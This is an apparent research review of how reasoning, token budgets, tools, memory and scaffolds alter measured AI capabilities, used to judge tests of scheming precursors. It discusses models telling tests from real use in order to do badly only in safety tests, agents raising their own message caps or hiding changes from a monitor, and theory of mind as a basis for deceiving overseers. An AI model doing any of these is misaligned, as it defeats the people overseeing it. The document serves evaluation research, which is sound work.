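Success on questions about real people and places doesn't prove that a model combined two facts, because its training text may have contained the combined answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born.

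The training data contained 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, it also contained the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts. The models learned the single facts and answered the unseen two-hop questions well with a chain of thought, but did no better than chance without one. The two open models assigned the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another question.

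The order in which the layers store the two facts does not explain this failure. If models stored facts in random layers, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, and accuracy should have been near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also tried to force the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. Rewarding the model for representing the intermediate person about a third of the way through its layers did not help either.

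The models could, however, combine two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with one they had already learned. For instance, after learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

For self-knowledge, this suggests that the source of the facts matters as well as the number of steps. If a model learns during training from one document that a company monitors its internal agents, and from another that it is one of those agents, it may not conclude that it is monitored unless it reasons in writing. Putting both facts in the system prompt makes that conclusion much easier to reach. The experiments did not test facts of this kind, and models may use facts learned in fine-tuning differently from facts learned in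 their original training.

### Filler tokens and the bare score

Without written reasoning, recent models do considerably better than older ones on two-hop questions made from facts they already know. On a set built to make guessing and memorised answers unlikely, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-hop and 18% of three-hop questions this way. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised its scores to 60% and 34%. With the same addition, Claude Opus 4 rose from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions and from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions. GPT-4, a much older model, answered only 9.7% of two-hop questions even with the most favourable prompt. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

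The added numbers are *filler tokens*, text with no bearing on the question. Filler didn't help in He and colleagues' rotation task because the model needed a long series of results, each depending on the one before. A two-hop question needs only a short series, and the extra positions may give the model more places to do the lookups in parallel, though this is a guess.

Gemini 3 Pro answered two-hop questions with and without filler in the prompt, and wrote nothing before its answer in either case. The estimated gain from written reasoning depends on which score is the baseline. Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 97% of the whole question set correctly when it could reason in writing. If Gemini 3 Pro did as well, written reasoning would add 51 percentage points to its two-hop score without filler and 37 to its score with filler. On three-hop questions, it would multiply the score by about 5.4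 without filler and 2.9 with it.

Repeating the question has a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.5 had to recall and add two numbers, such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died. Without worked examples in the prompt, it was right 65% of the time when the question appeared once and 85% when the prompt repeated it five times. Anyone reporting such a score therefore needs to state the filler, the number of repetitions and the number of worked examples. In ordinary use, a model's context usually contains text that could act as filler, which is a reason to treat the higher score as more realistic.

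Google does not let users switch off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro, so the test supplied the start of the model's answer and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. This unusual procedure may have lowered Gemini's scores. The model may also have sometimes reasoned without the interface returning the text, which would have raised them. However, a limit of 20 output tokens left little room for that, and the model's failure on four-hop questions is further evidence against it.

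The choice of facts also affects scores. With better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The questions also follow a small number of templates, so the percentages are a better measure of performance on this set than of two-hop reasoning in general.

### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human time

Counting hops works only for questions built from separate facts. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, uses a broader measure, the time a person needs to answer the same question. The paper extends earlier work by Ryan Greenblatt. Its 43 benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, knowledge and tool use, and include some questions about scheming. Prompts and limits on the output format prevented all 14 models from reasoning in writing.

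For each model, they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)))

The constant *b* determines how quickly success falls as questions take people longer. The chance of success is one half when log₂ *t* = *a*/*b*, and that value of *t* is the model's *50% time horizon*. For example, if *b* is 1 and the horizon is three minutes, the model should correctly answer 73% of questions that take a person a minute and a half, and 27% of those that take six minutes.

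GPT-5.5, the strongest model Ward and colleagues tested, has a horizon of about three minutes. The human times are uncertain because some were measured and others were estimated by Claude Opus 4.7, so they also measured difficulty in tokens. They gave o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, each question eight times and recorded the length of its shortest successful chain of thought. By this measure, GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of immediately answering a question that takes o3-mini about 1,500 tokens of reasoning.

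This is among the most direct measures of how much written reasoning a newer model can do without. It leaves out questions that o3-mini never solved, and GPT-5.5 may have memorized some answers. But Ward and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because reasoning models don't normally answer immediately and might do better with more careful prompting.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, has made the same kind of estimate for agents with reasoning and tools. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A week later, using a larger set of tasks, it raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that in March 2026, after publishing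 both figures, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations.

The roughly hundredfold ratio between the 320-minute and three-minute horizons doesn't measure how much written reasoning adds to a model's ability. The two horizons belong to different models, and even for a single model, horizons depend on the type of task. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR reports that horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter. A change in the type of task alone can therefore produce a hundredfold difference.

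METR's agents also have tools and a scaffold, so the ratio would count everything these add as an effect of written reasoning. The human times aren't equivalent either, because Ward and colleagues time people who have a calculator, paper and a pencil, whereas METR times professionals who have the same tools as the agent but less background than they would have in their own jobs. METR thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only 5 and used estimates for the rest.

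To get a meaningful multiplier, a tester would have to run one model on the same tasks with and without written reasoning, keep its tools and scaffold fixed, and fit a horizon to each set of results.

The growth rates are somewhat easier to compare. Ward and colleagues find that the horizon without written reasoning has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, while the horizon for agents that can reason in writing doubled about every 182 days. They attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. If both trends applied to the same tasks, the ratio between the two horizons would double roughly once a year, so any estimate of that ratio would soon be out of date. The evidence for this is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the slower trend runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes 182, so the two horizons may be growing equally fast.

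### When reasoning lowers the score

Written reasoning can also lower a score. On one MISR task, which requires an agent to change a setting that limits its context length, agents did better without written reasoning. Fronsdal and Lindner suggest that reasoning used up the limited context, leaving less room for actions. Acting without reasoning may also have made the agents' behaviour more varied and produced some lucky successes.

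More reasoning can also make a model too suspicious. Half of Baek and colleagues' prompts imitated the writing of AI researchers, and half imitated that of ordinary users. If we treat the researcher-style prompts as tests and the ordinary ones as real use, we can roughly measure how well each version tells the two apart. The last column of the table shows this measure, calculated from their published rates.

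| Model | Version | Answered "evaluation" on researcher-style prompts | Answered "evaluation" on ordinary prompts | Correct if style decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B | Instruct | 18.3% | 5.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-80B | Thinking | 57.5% | 27.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Instruct | 59.2% | 20.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | Thinking | 63.6% | 34.5% | 64.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | Instruct | 78.3% | 21.7% | 78.3% |
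| Kimi-K2 | Thinking | 95.8% | 60.5% | 67.7% |

By this measure, the thinking version of Qwen3-80B does better than the non-thinking version, but the thinking versions of the other two models do worse. Kimi-K2's thinking version labels nearly all the researcher-style prompts as tests, but it also wrongly labels most of the ordinary ones that way.

The measure is flawed because every prompt was in fact part of an experiment. A model that always answered "evaluation" would always have been right, and by that standard the thinking versions improved in all three pairs. But to do badly only in safety tests, a model must also recognise ordinary use. If it mistook 60% of its real conversations for tests, it would do badly in most of them, and its users would notice.

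## How much do larger token budgets, tools, memory and scaffolds add?

The best evidence on token budgets, tools, memory and scaffolds comes from general tasks such as mathematics, programming and web research rather than tests of scheming precursors. The size of a gain on a mathematics test is weak evidence of how much a self-reasoning score would rise. The conditions that make gains large or small are more likely to carry over, because an agent looking for a hidden message cap has to read files, run commands and recover from errors, as a programming agent does. In most of these studies the models could also reason in writing, so the figures measure what an augmentation adds beyond a chain of thought.

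### Larger token budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 AI Security Institute study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 with far more tokens than testers usually allow. The five benchmarks were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Every model used the same ReAct scaffold and had ten runs at each task. In five runs it was told whether its answers were right, and in the other five it was told only that they had been saved.

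A run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced older turns with a summary written by the model. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On most of the benchmarks, the score at a budget of *t* tokens is

score(*t*) = runs that produced a right answer within *t* tokens / all runs

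The model gets credit for a task if any of its answers is right, even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one, so this score cannot fall as the budget grows. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks.

The table shows the models' average gain between the usual token budget and the one tested. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives each gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

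| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

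A larger budget added only 1.3 points on TerminalBench because the usual budget is already so large that the increase was only 37% more tokens. The rate of improvement was not far below that on FrontierMath. This estimate is rough because it covers such a small increase, but all six models were still improving when they reached the token limit. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference.

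The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain. The test had only twelve problems, so each is worth about 8 points, and McFadyen and colleagues report a margin of 11 points on the average gain.

They also compared newer models with older ones on the five benchmarks and a set of hacking puzzles, using three measures. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of its five runs. *Efficiency* is the number of tokens it needs for the tasks within its reach, and *reliability* is how often it solves those tasks. Newer models had greater reach on all six sets of tasks and were more reliable on all except HealthBench. They used fewer tokens on four, but showed no clear improvement in efficiency on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

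A fixed budget may understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones, because the tasks that only a newer model can solve tend to be harder and often take many tokens. On FrontierMath, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models mostly kept improving up to larger budgets. A budget chosen to suit GPT-5 would have captured most of GPT-5's ability but a smaller share of GPT-5.4's. If the same happens with precursors, a developer who tests each new model at the same budget will underestimate how fast a precursor is growing. This effect won't appear on every test, because gains in token efficiency work against it.

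### Second tries and feedback

Part of the benefit of a larger token budget is that a model can answer again. Between a model's first submission and its best result, average scores rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 each on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On three of these benchmarks, the models made most of this gain within three or four submissions. Resubmission helped on HealthBench even though a larger budget did not, probably because a few short answers fit within the usual budget.

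Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it did not. Without feedback, 98% of runs on this benchmark ended because the model kept repeating an answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on success. Programming agents may need feedback less because they can often run their code to see whether it works.

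McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

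### Three scaffolds on the same questions

A scaffold can change a score even when it gives the model no additional tokens. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The first was a ReAct loop. In the second, the model played three roles in turn: a planner that divided the task, an actor that used the tools, and a rater that reviewed progress and could ask for changes. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan without tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

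Five models attempted each of 139 questions three times in each scaffold. Starace registered the predictions and the analysis before collecting data. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. It excludes runs that failed because of a fault in the software connecting to Claude.

| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
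| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The largest difference was for Opus, which answered 56% of the harder questions in the ReAct loop and 84% with a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The three Claude models fit that prediction on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where the strongest model had the largest gap between scaffolds. One possible reason is that Opus already got 83% of the easier questions right in the ReAct loop, so another scaffold could add little.

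The smallest gaps in the table may be noise. Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so chance alone produces a gap even when the scaffolds are equally good. A difference of 4 or 6 points for GPT-5.5 is therefore weak evidence that its scaffold mattered.

The 28-point gap for Opus also combines the effect of the tools with that of the scaffold's structure, because the ReAct agents had a web browser and no text editor, while the agents in the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. Haiku's results with those other two scaffolds are a cleaner comparison, since the tools were the same. Haiku got only 23% of the easier questions right when it planned everything first, which was clearly worse than its result with a planner, an actor and a rater. Structure alone can evidently make a large difference, and adding more of it doesn't always improve results.

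Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs were completed. The software fault behind the missing runs mostly affected Claude models in the two more structured scaffolds. Counting the failed runs as wrong answers reduces the gap for Opus from 28 points to 14. That is probably too harsh, because some of those runs would have succeeded, but leaving them out assumes that they would have gone as well as the completed ones.

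Starace switched the models' reasoning mode off to save money, although the registered plan had been to leave it on. A planner or a rater makes the model write a plan or a criticism that it might otherwise have produced in its own reasoning. The differences between scaffolds might therefore be smaller with reasoning on, which is how most people now use these models.

### Smaller changes to a scaffold

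Adding a single instruction can change an agent's score. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with and without an instruction to stop and report whenever it ran into difficulty. When the agent stopped, a script resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal but no advice. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, the instruction raised average scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. On command-line tasks, the changes were small, with some scores rising and others falling.

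Rodionov then let the script decide when to restart a lost game. The agent's instructions already included the rule for this, so the change gave it no new information. The change still closed between 34% and 60% of the gap to an agent designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3. It seems the agents did not reliably apply a rule they had been given. But the stop-and-report version also used more tokens, so some of its advantage may have come from extra computation.

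More information can also lower a score. In another of Rodionov's tests, agents worked through seven tutorial mazes before the scored one. The tutorials lowered the scores of agents based on GPT-5.5. They helped agents based on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at one level of reasoning effort and had small, mixed effects at a higher one.

Weak models complete so few tasks that a few extra successes from a scaffold can look like a large proportional gain. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026), in *Three Roles, One Model*, gave the small open model Qwen3-8B two helpers, both copies of itself. One summarised the conversation while preserving details such as passwords, and the other corrected the agent's code. The share of everyday app tasks it completed rose 1.6-fold, from 5.4% to 8.9%, which is an increase from 9 to 15 tasks out of 168.

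Differences between test procedures can easily be larger than that. McClendon and colleagues cite another study in which the same model, without memory, completed 15% of the tasks on average over four attempts. Averaging over more attempts doesn't in itself raise the score, so some other difference between the two set-ups must have had a larger effect than the two helpers.

Strong models can sometimes manage with very little. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, describe a scaffold of about 100 lines whose reported scores on a programming benchmark are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, although the scores come from different models and dates. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 finished the game Pokémon FireRed with a minimal scaffold that supplied only images, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with additional tools.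 (A strong model may also build such tools for itself, which makes it harder to say what the scaffold contributed.)

### Components that interfere

Developers often add several components to a scaffold at once, assuming that each will help. Liu (2026) tested this assumption in *More Is Not Always Better* by running all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Most of the experiments used the small model Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of questions, HotpotQA and GSM8K. HotpotQA requires a model to combine facts from different documents, and Liu scored each response from 0 to 1 by how closely its wording matched the correct answer. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

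On HotpotQA, the model scored higher with tools alone (0.233) than with all five components (0.177), averaged over ten repetitions. On the mathematics problems, it got 43% right with tools, structured reasoning and reflection. Adding planning and memory reduced this to 24%, about the same as with tools alone (22%).

Liu also calculated each component's *Shapley value*, the average change in score from adding that component, taken over every order in which the five can be added. On HotpotQA, tools had a value of +0.177 and planning −0.029. The tools figure is too high as a measure of what search contributes, because the tool instructions also contained the command for submitting an answer, and without them the model had no proper way to answer.

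An average like this can hide large differences between combinations. In a single run on HotpotQA, adding structured reasoning to tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to planning, tools and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. A tester who adds components one at a time and drops any that lowers the score could therefore miss a good combination.

The interference was weaker in stronger models. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, adding reflection to tools raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, whereas it had lowered the smaller model's score by the same amount. The extra components barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's score, which was 0.396 with tools alone and 0.398 with everything.

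Liu concludes that some smaller combination matched or beat the full set in every setting. This could partly reflect luck, because when a tester tries many combinations on 100 questions each, the best will often beat any particular one by chance. The repeated runs on HotpotQA largely rule out luck for the small model. The result for the 70B model comes from a single run, and the difference between the best combination and the full set is not statistically significant.

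The components were also modest. "Planning" and "memory" were short instructions in the prompt to plan or to keep track of what the model had found. Every task ended after four steps, which left little opportunity for notes to help.

### Memory across sessions

Memory matters much more when a task depends on an earlier session. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) had agents do customer support, IT operations and personal assistance over a series of sessions. In one session, a user might agree on a refund amount but ask the agent not to pay it yet. In a later session, the agent had to pay that amount, and an automatic check made sure the figure was available only in the agent's memory.

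Agents completed essentially none of these tasks without memory, but 55% to 100% of the simplest ones with it, depending on the type of task and of memory. The gain is this large because the tasks were designed to be impossible without the stored fact. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, also scored zero without memory.

The kind of memory greatly affected success rates when a fact had changed between sessions. A memory that retrieved passages similar to the current request gave success rates of 30% to 95% across three models and three types of task. It often returned the old and new values together without showing which was current. A summary that the software had a model rewrite after every session usually kept only the latest value, and gave success rates of 80% to 100%.

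Agents did not always use the correct facts they retrieved from memory. In one set of tests with changed facts, the retrieved text contained the correct value 55 times, and the agent acted on it 30 times. Opus 4.8 sometimes failed for a different reason. Given complete transcripts of the earlier sessions, it succeeded in only 75% of cases where three weaker models always succeeded. It quoted the correct refund amount but declined to pay without a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the agreement was the user's word. From the score alone, this caution would look like a lack of ability.

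Whether memory helps also depends on what it replaces. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), an open model that could see the full record of its work completed 38% of the tasks in one setting and 50% in another. When it could see only the last two exchanges and some retrieved passages, it completed 0% and 2%.

Summaries can also lose important details. OpenAI says repeated summarising can drop the reason an earlier fix failed, and that GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes in Codex when its context fills up. McFadyen and colleagues' long runs relied on summaries, so models that keep good notes might gain more from a large budget than the models they tested.

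### Search and other tools

There are many comparisons of the same model with and without search. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about facts that change quickly. Search raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 34% to 65% and GPT-5.4's from 49% to 70%. The small Qwen3-8B gained only 4 points, and Gemma 4 only 2.

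*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) found the opposite in a test on nuclear fusion. On 250 questions, retrieval raised Gemma 4's score from 34.7 to 48.5 but GPT-5.4's only from 63.2 to 63.9. The two results are compatible if retrieval helps only when a model lacks the relevant knowledge and has the skill to use what it finds. GPT-5.4 probably already knew most of what was in the fusion documents. No model can know facts that changed after its training, so on questions about such facts, the gain depends more on how well the model uses what it finds.

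Using search results well is harder than finding them. Hu and colleagues analysed the mistakes of the two best systems and found that the model had often retrieved the pages it needed but was then misled by conflicting information. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) supports this. The models it tested scored almost the same at checking claims without search, but search added 42 points for gpt-oss-120b and only 27 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

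Repeated searching doesn't always improve on a single search. *CORTEX* (2026) tested questions that require a model to connect two documents. Repeated searching raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 25 points, to 63%, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 13 points. GPT-5.4 answered 96% of such questions when given the right two documents, and 47% from its own knowledge.

*RAP* (2026) tested models on trends in research and found that a fixed set of search results made GPT-6 Sol better at recognising changes that had already happened but worse at forecasting future ones. The same pattern might appear in a precursor test where a model has to predict how people will react to its actions.

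Developers sometimes publish a new model's scores with and without tools. According to hugobowne's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's results from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on that exam without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and up to 3 million tokens. The model used written reasoning in both cases.

Comparing one model's score without tools to another's score with tools can reverse their ranking. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 59.0% without tools. That is 2 points above the earlier model's score without tools, but nearly 6 points below that model's score with tools.

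Tools made a much bigger difference to Fable 5 on GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks based on real PDF documents. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model passed 29.8% without tools, 72.7% in an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. Code presumably lets the model enlarge a page, extract its text and calculate exactly, so a weakness at reading documents no longer limits it.

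### What decides the size of a gain

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam varied roughly threefold depending on what the testers added. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which studies whether search agents depend on searching, reports three more results for this exam.

| What changed | Models | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Search tools added | MiniMax M2.5, Seed 2.0, Kimi K2.6 | 5.8, 8.0, 9.0 |
| Search, code and a 3-million-token budget added | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.9 |
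| Budget raised from 64,000 to 5 million tokens, no feedback | Average of six models | 8.3 |
| The same increase, with feedback | Average of six models | 15.5 |
| Ten short runs instead of one long run | Average of six models | 18.9 |

The gains in these rows can't be added together because the rows use different sets of questions and different baselines. They are also a poor guide to gains on other tasks. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, search added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5, five times as much as on Humanity's Last Exam. It added 49.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which answered fewer BrowseComp questions correctly without search.

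A model's general strength is a poor predictor of how much it will gain. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), the weakest and strongest of five leading models gained the most from web search. Stronger models can use tools better, but they also need them less and have less room to improve. A model that scores 90% without tools can gain at most 10 points. Partly for this reason, some researchers convert gains into the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect.

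A gain measured on one model can also become irrelevant when the next model appears. Rodionov's instruction added at most 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same benchmark, up from its predecessor's 7.8%, which leaves at most 0.1 points for a better scaffold to add.

Whether another augmentation helps can depend on the token budget. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs began to outperform one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, this happened only between 5 and 10 million tokens, because at smaller budgets each short run ended before the agent had made enough progress. A tester who tried repeated attempts only at a small budget might wrongly conclude that they don't help with command-line work.

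Feedback may be the most important condition for precursor tests. An agent trying to raise its own message cap can reread the file to see whether the change worked and, like a programming agent, keep trying if it didn't. An agent trying to hide a change from a monitor may learn that it has failed only when someone intervenes, so gains measured without feedback are a better guide for that kind of task. If the agent gets only one attempt, even those gains are too high, because they count every later answer as well as the first.

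## When does an augmented score overstate the model's own ability?

A high augmented score may reflect the scaffold more than the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports an extreme case from ComtradeBench, which tests whether an agent can collect records from an unreliable data service by fetching every page, retrying after faults and discarding duplicates. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points out of 100. A script with no language model scored 96.8 because the scaffold handled the faults, pages and duplicates by itself.

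The scoring was also flawed because it rewarded a well-formed report even if its records were invented. The researchers then left these decisions to the models and checked the submitted records against the correct ones. With these changes, eight models scored from zero (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B) to 0.974 out of 1 (Claude Fable 5).

The same objection applies to precursor tests. If an agent in an elaborate scaffold raises its own message cap, the model may have realised on its own that the cap applied to it, or it may have had help from the scaffold author's insight, a hint in the prompt, feedback over many attempts, or a search result containing the answer.

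### An insight built into the scaffold

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark of unfamiliar games, describes scaffolds that researchers built with a few of the games in mind. With one of these scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The model could evidently carry out a good strategy when it had one, but the 97.1% is not evidence that it could have found the strategy itself.

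Another model can also write the scaffold. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones. The tasks tested *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or intends.

Theory of mind is a precursor of scheming. To deceive someone, an agent has to plan for that person to hold a false belief, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this requires representing the belief. *AI Deception* (2025) lists theory of mind, along with self-knowledge and situational awareness, as a precondition of deception by AI, and *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) calls it a requirement for strategic deception. An agent that wants to hide a change from a human overseer must keep track of what the overseer has seen and will conclude. The test questions require similar tracking, such as working out where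 Ben will look for the keys if Anna moves them while he is out of the room. The analogy is imperfect, because the questions are about characters in stories and make it obvious that beliefs matter, whereas a schemer would have to notice that for itself.

A strong model, the *builder*, received 195 sample questions with answers and wrote a program around a weaker model, the *target*. The builder could test the program on the samples and revise it. The researchers then ran the finished program on 3,900 questions from four benchmarks. Over 72 runs, they varied the builder, its reasoning effort, the coding software it worked in and the target.

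In 57 of these runs the target was GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 48.8% without a scaffold. Every scaffold raised that score, though the size of the gain depended heavily on the builder. The average with a scaffold was 76.3% and the best run reached 91.2%, well above the 61.9% that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without one.

| Builder of the scaffold | GPT-5.4-mini's average score | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
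| None | 48.8% | – |
| Grok-0.1 | 56.3% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68.1% | 19.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low effort | 71.1% | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest effort | 85.6% | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.7 |

The target is the same in every row, so a tester who reported 87.5% as GPT-5.4-mini's theory of mind would partly be reporting GPT-5.5's.

Qian and colleagues suggest that scaffolds mainly recover competence that the target has but fails to use. Records of how the scaffolds produced their answers, available for 18 runs, make this doubtful for the best scores. In the 91.2% run, code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions. In one run with a scaffold by Opus 4.7, code or fixed rules answered every question, and the score was still 87.9%. But a scaffold by Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 87.0% with rules answering fewer than half of the questions, so the target can contribute substantially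 when the scaffold allows it.

Stronger target models gained less from scaffolds. Gemini-3.5-flash scored 76.1% without a scaffold and gained 11 points on average, while GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 with the same five builders. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM, the benchmark whose questions are easiest to reduce to rules. The scaffold lowered Gemini's score in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark.

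Across both targets, the gain on a benchmark correlated at 0.75 with the *headroom*, the distance between the bare score and 100%. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because both quantities are calculated by subtracting the bare score, so a low bare score makes both larger.

The eight strongest scaffolds corrected 83% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors and turned 7% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Many of the remaining errors involved beliefs about beliefs. On one benchmark, accuracy was 99.9% on questions about where an object actually was, but 70% on questions with four nested beliefs (what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks, and so on). Accuracy was also lower on stories that included deception (77%) than on those that didn't (83%), and it was 68% on the hardest type of question about inferring a person's goal from a series of actions. A schemer may well need this kind of reasoning,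 for instance to predict what an overseer suspects about its intentions.

### Hints that name the missing step

A prompt can also supply the step that a test was meant to measure. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) used SimpleToM, a benchmark that asks separately what a person in a story knows and what the person will do. In a typical story, a shopper picks up a closed can of crisps that have gone mouldy. The small model Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the knowledge questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50%. The model systematically predicted that people would act on information they didn't have.

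A reminder about the person's state of mind raised the model's score on behaviour to 63.2%. The model could already identify that state of mind, so the reminder mainly told it that the information was relevant. A test of applied theory of mind should measure whether the model recognises that relevance, and even with the reminder the model scored only 13 points above guessing. Saxena and colleagues caution that a gain like this proves the score under the ordinary prompt understated what the model can achieve, but not that the model already had all the knowledge it needed.

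The content of a hint affects the score more than the extra reasoning it prompts. In *SimpleToM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, telling models to think step by step left much of the gap. Reminders, combined with an instruction to think about what each person was aware of, raised three models' scores to about 95%. MISR guards against this problem by using hint levels that vary how much the instructions give away.

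Testers can also give hints by accident. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how researchers misjudged the age at which children develop theory of mind because their experiments contained unintended cues. A precursor test would have the same problem if, for example, the agent started in a folder whose only file was named "message_limit".

### Search in place of judgment

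Suppose an agent changes settings at random and has a 5% chance of finding the right change on each try. If it gets 30 independent tries and a signal when it succeeds, it will pass with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, even though it gains no insight from one try to the next.

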